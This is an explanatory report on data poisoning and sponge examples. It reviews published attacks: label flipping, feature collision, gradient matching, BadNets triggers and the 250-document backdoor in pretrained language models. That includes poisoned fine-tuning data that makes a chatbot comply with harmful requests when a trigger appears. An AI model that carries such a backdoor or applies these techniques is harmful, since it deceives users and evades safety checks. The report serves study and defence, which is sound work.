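# Data poisoning and sponge examples: attacks on what machine learning systems learn and on what they cost to run

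## What are data poisoning and sponge examples?

Data poisoning and sponge examples are two kinds of attack on machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Data poisoning interferes with what a system learns. Sponge examples make a trained system slow or expensive to run, without changing what it has learned.

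In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models, the systems behind chatbots, by planting 250 documents in their training text. They tested models of several sizes, and every model produced gibberish after a chosen phrase and normal text otherwise. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested a sponge example on Microsoft Azure's translator, a commercial service they had not helped train. Their 50-character input increased the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

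Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. This is the usual definition in the research literature. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* defines it more narrowly, as people distributing online content designed to corrupt a model's training data. That definition fits text scraped from the web but leaves out, for example, a contractor who slips bad examples into a private dataset.

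Many poisoning attacks aim to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a pattern in an image or a situation. In the gibberish experiment, it was the chosen phrase. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Other poisoning attacks are cruder. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, give the example of label flipping, where the attacker attaches wrong labels to training examples and the model gets worse overall.

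A sponge example is an input built to maximise the energy or time a model spends on it. Anyone can make a model do more work by sending it a longer input, so Shumailov and colleagues asked how much more work a model could do on one text or image than on another with the same number of characters or pixels. The usual measure is the amplification factor, which is the energy or time used on the attacking input divided by that used on a comparable ordinary input. In the translator test, the amplification factor for time was 6,000. "Energy-latency attack" is the wider name for any attack that raises a model's energy use or response time.

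Data poisoning is a much older subject than sponge examples. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) traces poisoning research back to 1993. The paper also combines the two subjects in an attack called sponge poisoning, which tampers with training so that the finished model uses more energy or time on ordinary inputs.

### How a model learns and how it runs

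A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion of them. Training sets their values. To train a model, a developer first picks a loss, a formula that turns the gap between the model's output and the wanted output into a single number. Write the training examples as pairs of an input xᵢ and a wanted output yᵢ, and the parameters as w. Training then looks for values of w that make this sum small:

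total loss = Σᵢ L(xᵢ, yᵢ, w)

It gets there in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew. It then moves each parameter a little in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · (gradient of the loss)

The factor η, the learning rate, keeps the steps small. If η is 0.01 and the loss rises at a rate of 0.3 as some parameter grows, the step lowers that parameter by 0.003. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples rather than the whole dataset, and training takes many steps. An open model that Souly and colleagues used in some of their tests had gone through 71,000 batches at the halfway point of its training. Every example in a batch contributes to the gradient regardless of who supplied it, which makes data poisoning possible.

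Inference means running the trained model on an input, with its parameters fixed. For a model that sorts images into classes, inference usually takes one pass through the network, and the energy it uses depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses. That energy often differs between images of the same size, because some hardware saves work by skipping zeros, and the number of zeros among the values computed inside the network depends on the image.

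Language models have a second, larger source of variation in how they handle text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which common English token lists split into 4 tokens. With one letter mistyped, the word is still 16 characters long but becomes 7 tokens.

A language model takes the tokens so far and estimates, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. During training, the loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that did come next. (The standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 50% and about 4.6 for 1%.) During use, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this until it picks the end-of-sequence token,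 which marks the end of the output, or reaches a length limit set by the operator. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs of the network, and an attacker who can delay the end-of-sequence token can multiply the amount of computation.

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token on an enormous quantity of general text, much of it scraped from the public web. Post-training then turns the result into an assistant or agent. Typically, the developer trains the model further on sets of good answers, collects human comparisons between pairs of answers, and then adjusts the model towards the kind of answer that people preferred. An attacker can try to poison any of these datasets. Almost anyone can publish a web page that might be scraped for pretraining, but post-training data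 is smaller and often comes from hired contributors, so the attacker has to be one of them or tamper with their work.

### Access and security goals

How much an attacker knows matters a lot when comparing results. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), defines the standard terms. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and parameters. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge and can only send inputs and observe the responses, as any customer could. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the parameters.

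Shumailov and colleagues tested attacks at both ends of this range. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute a gradient with respect to the input and alter the input step by step to increase the model's computation, much as training adjusts the parameters to reduce error. An attacker without the parameters can try many inputs, time the responses, and breed new inputs from the slowest ones. Shumailov and colleagues add a third case, the blind attacker, who cannot take measurements on the target and has to reuse sponge examples found on another model.

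Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access. That is right as a minimum, but *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, lists numerous white-box attacks, each designed for a specific environment or type of model. An amplification factor measured in a white-box attack gives an idea of the worst case, but it doesn't show what an anonymous customer could do.

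For poisoning, what the attacker controls matters more than what the attacker knows. The attacker in the gibberish experiment needed a way to get documents into the training data, but could create them without seeing the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues treat an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately. They list control of training data and the ability to send queries as separate capabilities, and they reserve the term "model poisoning" for attackers who directly control the model's parameters.

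They also sort attacks by goal, using three goals that computer security has long worked with:

- Integrity: the system does what its owner intends. An attacker who violates it gets outputs that serve the attacker's purpose.
- Availability: users get timely and reliable access to the system.
- Confidentiality: private information stays private, whether it is in the training data or in the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues call this goal "privacy", and note that traditional security taxonomies prefer the older word.

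For generative systems, which produce outputs such as text and images, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on those outputs.

Sponge examples fall under availability. The category for poisoning depends on its effect. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an attack on availability if it ruins a model's accuracy on everything, and as an attack on integrity if it plants a backdoor or changes the answer for a few chosen inputs. A backdoor phrase can also switch off a chatbot's refusals, which is misuse. Poisoning can also help breach confidentiality, since some researchers have used it to make facts about the rest of the training data easier to infer.

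Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticize this overlap in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute. They object that model poisoning has three identification numbers in the NIST scheme and that some entries describe identical attacks from different angles. They instead classify attacks by technique into eleven types, two of which are data poisoning and energy-latency attacks, and link each type to the harm it can do. Their scheme is probably easier for a practitioner to look things up in. The NIST index is especially awkward for sponge examples because it lists energy-latency attacks only for predictive systems such as classifiers, although Shumailov and colleagues got their largest effects on language models. For generative systems, NIST mentions the same kind of harm elsewhere, as "increased computation" in a diagram and as "time-consuming background tasks"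 among the instructions that an attacker can hide in a web page or document.

### When the attacker acts, and what suffers

A simpler division is mostly enough for the attacks in this report. The attacker acts either during training or during use, and the attack either damages the model's output or increases the time or energy needed to run it. Of the entries below, only the adversarial example still needs a definition. It is an input that the attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong.

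| When the attacker acts | The output suffers | The cost suffers |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Ordinary data poisoning, including backdoors | Sponge poisoning |
| During use | Adversarial examples | Sponge examples |

The rows show when the attacker acts. For attacks in the training row, the harm nearly always comes later, once people are using the model. A backdoor partly fits both rows, because someone has to supply the trigger during use. It belongs with training because the trigger does nothing without the poisoned data.

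*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes the sponge poisoning attacker as someone who controls a fraction of the training data. Cinà and colleagues, who introduced the attack, assumed an attacker with more access, who tampers with some of the gradient steps, as a company hired to do the training could. Planting documents on the web would not be enough for this attack, which in NIST's terms is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning.

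Some attacks are also hard to assign to one column. Li and colleagues include among adversarial attacks a method that perturbs an image so that a model describing it delays its end-of-sequence token. The method uses the technique of an adversarial example, but it belongs in the cost column because it aims to make the model run longer. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* defines sponge examples more narrowly, as inputs that increase inference energy without changing the model's predicted class. Shumailov and colleagues' definition has no such condition. Their sponge examples may well produce useless answers, which didn't matter for their purposes.

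### Two meanings of "denial of service"

In ordinary computer security, a denial-of-service attack stops legitimate users from getting a service, typically by overloading it. Machine learning papers use the term for two kinds of attack. The first makes a model take so long or use so much energy that other users have to wait or a battery runs out. The second makes the model's output useless without slowing the model down.

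Shumailov and colleagues say sponge examples are, to their knowledge, the first denial-of-service attack on the machine learning components of a system. The claim depends on using "denial-of-service" to mean driving up the computing resources a model uses, and they concede that poisoning which wrecks a model's accuracy "can perhaps be seen as an availability attack". Cinà and colleagues use the phrase in both senses within a single paragraph, for lost accuracy in earlier poisoning work and for wasted energy in their own. Souly and colleagues call their gibberish attack "denial-of-service", but "gibberish backdoor" is a less confusing name, since they mean only that the output is useless. They judged success by how improbable the generated text was, not by how much computation it took.

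An attack can even increase one of the two kinds of harm while reducing the other. Vassilev and colleagues list, among availability attacks on generative systems, hidden instructions that give a model a time-consuming task to do before it answers. They also list instructions that make it end its output before producing anything, which leaves the user with no answer and the operator with a smaller bill.

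## How does changing the training data change what a model does?

Suppose a program makes an estimate by averaging 1,000 measurements. Of these, 990 are genuine and average 0, and an attacker plants the other 10, each with a value of 100. The average is then (990 × 0 + 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 1. Although the attacker supplies only 1% of the data, they can choose the average by changing the planted values. Ten values of 500, for example, would make it 5.

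Taking an average is training in its smallest form. The average is the number w that minimises the sum of squared gaps, Σᵢ (xᵢ − w)², which is a training loss with a single parameter. The gradient of each term is 2(w − xᵢ), so a value pulls on w in proportion to its distance from it. At w = 1, the honest values pull down with a total of 2 × 990 × 1 = 1,980 and the planted values pull up with 2 × 10 × 99 = 1,980, so w stays there. (The median would hardly have moved, which is why some defences use robust estimators of that kind.)

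Training also brings a neural network to a point where the pulls of its training examples balance, but the network has far more parameters. Poison can therefore change its behaviour on some inputs while barely affecting the rest. Attackers can use poisoning to make the model worse in general, to get one chosen input misclassified, or to plant a backdoor. Researchers developed the basic methods for all three on classifiers, mostly image classifiers.

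### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker picks the data, but the developer's training procedure picks the parameters. The attacker therefore has to solve an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, state it for an attacker who alters some of the images in a training set. In the notation used so far:

choose Δ to minimise A(w*(Δ)),

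where w*(Δ) is the w that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ, w)

The second line is ordinary training on N images xᵢ with labels yᵢ. Δᵢ is the change the attacker makes to image i, and Δ is all these changes together. The attacker controls only P of the N images, so Δᵢ is zero for the others. No pixel can change by more than ε. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and with an ε of 8 or 16, a person glancing at the image would still give it the same label. Training produces the parameters w*(Δ), which depend on the attacker's changes.

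A is the attacker's own loss, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. It differs with the goal:

- For general damage, A is the model's loss on clean examples with a minus sign in front, so that minimising A makes the model as bad as possible.
- For one chosen input x_t, A is L(x_t, y_adv, w), where y_adv is the wrong label the attacker wants it to get.
- For a backdoor, A is the average loss on inputs that contain the trigger, measured against the attacker's label. The attacker also needs the loss on clean inputs to stay low.

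An attacker who adds new examples faces the same problem, with extra terms in the training sum.

To improve a poisoned image step by step, the attacker has to know how a small change in one pixel would change the finished parameters, w*(Δ). For the average, there is a formula. For a deep network, this is hard to compute because the pixel's effect passes through every later training step. The attacker would have to differentiate through the whole training run, which Geiping and colleagues call intractable. The attacker also usually doesn't know the random numbers that training starts from or the order of the batches.

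Attacks on deep networks therefore use approximations. MetaPoison, an attack that Geiping and colleagues used for comparison, simulates only a couple of training steps ahead. Even so, by their count, making one set of poisoned images takes as much computation as about 8,900 normal training passes through the dataset.

### General damage

The inner problem is manageable for the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. It separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible on each side, and only the training points near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, affect its position. If one of those points moves slightly, the boundary shifts smoothly by a calculable amount.

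*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack that adds a mislabelled image to the training set. The attacker copies an image from one class and gives it the label of the other. The attacker then calculates which small change to the planted image would most increase the classifier's loss on a separate set of images, makes that change, retrains the classifier, and repeats these steps until the loss stops rising.

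They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using classifiers trained on 100 images each to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 or 4 from 0. In the runs they show in detail, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image did much less damage than mislabelling it and then optimising it. The optimisation also changed the images in ways that make sense to a person, such as straightening the lower stroke of the 7 until it looked more like a 1.

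One image in a hundred is 1%, the same share as in the averaging example, and a classifier trained on so little data is easy to disturb. The results also varied a lot between runs. Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic but useful for a worst-case analysis. They also assumed that the attacker chooses the label, which they call an important practical limitation because in many systems a trusted person does the labelling.

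Random wrong labels do much less damage than optimised poison. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave random wrong labels to part of a training set of 8,000 MNIST images. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. One optimised image did more harm to some of Biggio and colleagues' classifiers than 1,600 random wrong labels did to Khan and Abusaqer's, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

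Poisoning that damages a model's general performance is hard to hide, because a developer who checks the model's accuracy will see the drop and can refuse to use the model.

### Misclassifying one chosen input

An attacker might want to change how a model classifies a single input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email but has nothing to gain from ruining the filter. The simplest method is to put the target itself into the training data with the wrong label, but anyone who reviews the labels could catch that. Shafahi and colleagues wanted poison with labels that a reviewer would agree with, an approach called a clean-label attack. An attacker could then leave the poisoned images on the web and wait for someone to collect and label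 them.

Their method is called feature collision. The last layer of an image classifier makes its decision from a list of numbers computed by the layers before it, called the image's features. Write f(x) for the features of image x, t for the target image, and b for a base image from the class that the attacker wants the target to end up in. The poisoned image p is

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

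The first term is small when the network's features for x are close to those of the target. The second is small when x looks like the base image, and β sets its weight. If the target is a fish and the base is a dog, the resulting picture looks like a dog to a person but has nearly the same features as the fish. The reviewer labels it "dog". Training then moves the last layer's boundary to put the picture among the dogs, and the fish ends up on the same side because it is so close to the picture in feature space.

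Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on transfer learning, where a developer takes a network someone else trained, keeps its earlier layers fixed and retrains only the last one for a new task. They used 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target, and it always worked. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

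They explain that this level of success doesn't hold in general. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example perfectly, including the poisoned one.

When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, a single poisoned image failed. The earlier layers learned to tell it from the target, so the poisoned image's features moved back among those of its own class and the target's stayed where they were. To prevent this, they used 50 poisoned images made from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity. This raised the success rate to about 60% when the target was a bird and the wanted label was "dog". These tests used a small network and CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The network also started from parameters already trained on clean data, which made it easier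 to attack than a network trained from scratch.

Geiping and colleagues aimed at training from scratch, and they matched gradients instead of features. If the developer trained on the target with the wrong label, each step would push the parameters in a particular direction, given by the gradient of L(x_t, y_adv, w). Call that gradient g_t. The attacker can't insert the mislabelled target, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their combined gradient, g_p, points in nearly the same direction. The attack takes an already trained clean model, keeps its parameters fixed, and changes the poisoned images to maximise

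(g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A training step of size η along −g_p changes the attacker's loss by about −η(g_t · g_p). If the gradients are aligned, the developer lowers that loss while trying only to fit the training images.

Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole training run. If the steps are small enough and the full training gradient stays aligned with the attacker's gradient by at least some fixed amount, training keeps lowering the attacker's loss until it reaches a point where that loss is flat. The alignment condition is strong, because the attacker arranges it for one set of parameters and the developer's model passes through many others. When Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment, it stayed positive throughout training in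 a poisoned network but became negative after the first phase in a clean one.

Geiping and colleagues' method takes little compute because it needs only one trained model and processes only the poisoned images. They estimate that poisoning ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, would take over 500 GPU-days with MetaPoison, while their own attack took less than four GPU-hours. They altered 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, and 80% of their attacks succeeded against an 18-layer network trained from scratch.

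They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design. The attacker's label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs but came first in only one. The test used a single target image and pixel changes up to four times as large, so it is fairly weak evidence about commercial systems.

Similar methods have since appeared for models that combine images and text. Li and colleagues describe an attack that gives images of one concept nearly the same internal representation as images of another, so the model describes the second concept when given an image of the first.

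### Backdoors

An attacker who poisons a model to misclassify one input has to choose that input before training. With a backdoor, the attacker can add the trigger to any input later, but this requires some control over the inputs the model receives in use.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied how a company that trains a network for a customer could secretly plant a backdoor in it. They took MNIST images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, gave these copies a wrong label and added them to the training set. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, the single bright pixel made the network give the intended wrong label to at least 99.9% of the test images it was added to, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

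Their more serious test used a detector for US traffic signs and a dataset of 8,612 images. The trigger was a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger on them as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

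In these experiments, Gu and colleagues let the dishonest trainer change anything about the training procedure, and in some of the digit experiments they had to adjust the step size and batch size to make the attack work. They report that the digit attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were backdoored, but that is still a large share of the data.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can add only a few examples. They tried two kinds of attack on face recognition, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

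In the first attack, the trigger was one person's face. The attackers added five slightly noisy copies of one photograph to the training data, labelled as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the trained network identified every further noisy copy as that other person. Its accuracy on clean images was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for an unpoisoned network.

In the second, the trigger was a pair of glasses that anybody could wear. With 57 planted images of people in purple sunglasses, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. The glasses in the planted images could be faint, at 20% opacity, as long as the attacker later showed them at full opacity. Faint black-framed reading glasses were much harder for the network to learn. With 57 planted images, the large version worked only 7% of the time, and it took 577 images to get every style of glasses above 90%.

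Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing real glasses, from five angles each. For two of the friends, 40 planted images were enough for the sunglasses to work in every photograph. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200. The planted images had to include real photographs as well as digitally edited ones, so an attacker would need to prepare some with the actual glasses.

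Researchers have since also planted backdoors in language models, using example instructions and human preference data, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026).

### Why networks learn triggers and clean tests miss them

A simple classifier shows why a trigger is easy to learn. It scores each class by multiplying pixel values by weights and adding up the results. Suppose the trigger is a white square of nine pixels in a corner that is black in every clean image. Black pixels have the value 0, so the weights on those nine pixels don't affect clean predictions, and training can set them to whatever fits the poisoned examples. If white has the value 1 and each of the nine weights for the attacker's class is 2, the square adds 18 to that class's score. The clean data does almost nothing to counteract the poison, unlike in the averaging example, where 990 honest values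 pulled the average back.

Khan and Abusaqer's results are consistent with this. They used the same kind of square as a trigger on MNIST and poisoned 5% of the training images. Logistic regression learned the trigger with a 98.6% attack success rate, and its accuracy on clean images was practically unchanged. Their random forest learned the same trigger perfectly, so a classifier doesn't have to be a deep network, or even a network, to have a backdoor.

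The trigger is also the most reliable clue in the poisoned examples. The faces or digits differ between images, but the trigger and the label stay the same, so the gradients of the poisoned examples all tend to strengthen the link between trigger and label. If the original content contradicts the label, as in a stop sign labelled "speed limit", the trigger is the only feature that explains the label. The trigger's size matters too. Chen and colleagues suggest that the purple sunglasses worked better than the black frames because they cover more of the face around the eyes.

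A deep network has enough capacity to learn this link alongside its normal task. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit networks responded specifically to the trigger. (A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies across the whole image to detect a pattern.) They found no such filters in the traffic sign detector, where the trigger appeared at different sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in a later layer were active only when the trigger was present. These observations were made on finished networks, so they show where the backdoor ended up but reveal less about why the networks learned it so quickly.

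A customer who receives a trained model typically measures its accuracy on held-out images and accepts the model if the accuracy is high enough. None of those images contains the trigger, and the customer cannot measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. An attack on one chosen input is even harder to find this way, since it would affect at most one test image.

Some backdoors reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The average clean accuracy of the traffic sign detector with the bomb trigger fell by only 2.9 percentage points, from 90.0% to 87.1%, and Gu and colleagues considered this close enough to pass a validation test. But its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who compared it, class by class, with a model without the backdoor might well have become suspicious.

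### How the early attacks hold up under realistic training

Papers that introduce an attack tend to test it under conditions that suit it. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated four clean-label attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, were aimed at a single target. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. The other two attacks were backdoors with no visible trigger in the training images.

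Under their original conditions, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added data augmentation, the standard practice of randomly flipping and cropping images during training, those rates fell to 51% and 19%. Replacing an outdated network with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, also cut one backdoor's success rate from 69% to as low as 18%. The researchers found that some of the supposedly clean images were plainly damaged, including a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable.

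They then defined a standard test in which the attacker may alter 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255, and the developer trains a network from scratch. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the same test and compared their results with those of the older attacks. The figures are success rates over 100 trials for three network designs.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
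|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, made with one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, made with two networks of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The older attacks almost never succeed, whereas Shafahi and colleagues reported 100% success when retraining only the last layer. Gradient matching still works, but its success rate is well below its best result on the same dataset, which was 90% on ResNet-18 with twice the allowed pixel change.

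Part of the difference between the methods comes from whether the attacker prepares for augmentation. Without this preparation, gradient matching worked every time against a developer who didn't augment the training data, but only 32.5% of the time against one who did. When Geiping and colleagues randomly flipped and cropped the poisoned images while making them, success against augmentation rose to 91%. So a defence that works against an earlier attack may fail once the attacker plans for it.

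Tom Goldstein, of the University of Maryland, co-wrote *Poison Frogs!*, *Witches' Brew* and the benchmark, so the three papers are not independent. If anything, this makes the poor results for feature collision more convincing, because he helped publish evidence against his own earlier attack. The good results for gradient matching would benefit more from an outside check.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about the simplest kind of backdoor, in which a visible trigger comes with a wrong label. All four attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues analyzed use correct labels, which make a backdoor harder to plant because the network can predict the label from the image's content and has little need of the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer repeated the simple version in 2026 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100%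 for every classifier and poisoning rate. Their study confirms that the basic effect is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't test the effect under realistic training, because they used small images, no deep networks and poisoning rates of 5% to 20%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also object to how researchers measure the attacker's budget. Most papers give it as a poisoning rate, a percentage of the training data. But they found that even at a fixed percentage, success can depend strongly on the size of the dataset, so rates from different papers can't simply be compared. Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack is an example of how a percentage can mislead. Their 57 images were less than 0.01% of the dataset, but the average person in it had only about 470 images, so the planted images would have made up more than a tenth of the training images under a typical target's name.

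## How many poisoned documents does a language model need to see?

Researchers studying the poisoning of pretraining data used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, which is all the text a model trains on. In a 2024 experiment that Souly and colleagues later built on, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 0.1% of the corpus and planted several kinds of backdoor.

If attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters trains on 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion. If each document has 1,680 tokens, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the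 same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether larger models trained on larger corpora need that much more poison.

### 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

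Each poisoned document started with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team scattered these documents randomly through the training data. They chose a gibberish backdoor partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals is harder to study at that stage because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse.

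To measure success they used perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is. If a text has n tokens and a model gives the i-th one a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss per token. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for an even choice among 20 tokens. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random text. Souly and colleagues took 300 prompts from ordinary documents, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. After reading the outputs, they judged that an increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded, and they counted this as a successful attack.

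The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model and dataset size tested, and the increase in perplexity was above 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The team tested no numbers in between, so the minimum could be lower than 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The largest model's share is about 600 times smaller than the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues had assumed.

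The backdoors also appeared at about the same point in training in small and large models, so the large models' extra clean text made little difference. Because the poison was spread evenly, a small and a large model that were both halfway through training had seen the same number of poisoned documents, although the large one had seen over 20 times as much clean text.

One likely reason, as with image classifiers, is that clean data hardly ever contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which may make up for any dilution. The two explanations are hard to separate because model size and dataset size mostly grew together in the experiment. Only the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models show the effect of changing the amount of clean data alone, and only over a fourfold range.

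### A second behaviour

Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they continued pretraining a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poisoned documents mixed into the data.

In one test they trained models for 300 more steps and varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%. Each batch contained 1,024 pieces of text, so the 300 steps included about 300 poisoned pieces at the lowest rate and 15,000 at the highest. The attack succeeded about equally often at different poisoning rates once the models had seen the same number of poisoned pieces, which took more steps at lower rates.

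In another test, they started from three points in Pythia's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and fed the model batches made up entirely of poison. From all three starting points, the attack success rate was high after four batches. The amount of clean text the model had already seen didn't matter, though it varied by a factor of four.

Four full batches are about 4,100 poisoned pieces of text, far more than 250, so the number needed depends on the behaviour and on how the poison is arranged. Souly and colleagues found that poison works less efficiently when more of it is packed into each batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data, and that packing the poison together leaves fewer steps that contain any. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread thinly through the corpus, which is the more efficient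 arrangement.

### Fine-tuning, instruction data and preference data

Souly and colleagues also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that trains a model on good answers. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests only when they contained the trigger.

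The training data for Llama contained three kinds of example: harmless requests with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and with none that didn't. When a request contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger, the model complied 7% of the time.

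They then raised the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed. In an appendix they fit a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^b)

To keep the success rate the same as n grows, the attacker has to keep 0.86^b · ln n constant. When n goes from 1,000 to 100,000, ln n grows by a factor of 1.67, so b has to rise by ln(1.67)/ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. The attacker therefore needs three or four more examples when there is a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one summarizes the range they tested fairly well but is a poor guide beyond it.

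Other training choices matter more than the amount of clean data. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But across a 16-fold range of learning rates, the number needed went from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of Llama's fine-tuning, the attacker needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. When they came at the beginning, later clean training could erase most of their effect. The finding that the required number stays nearly constant therefore applies mainly to poison mixed evenly into the rest of the data.

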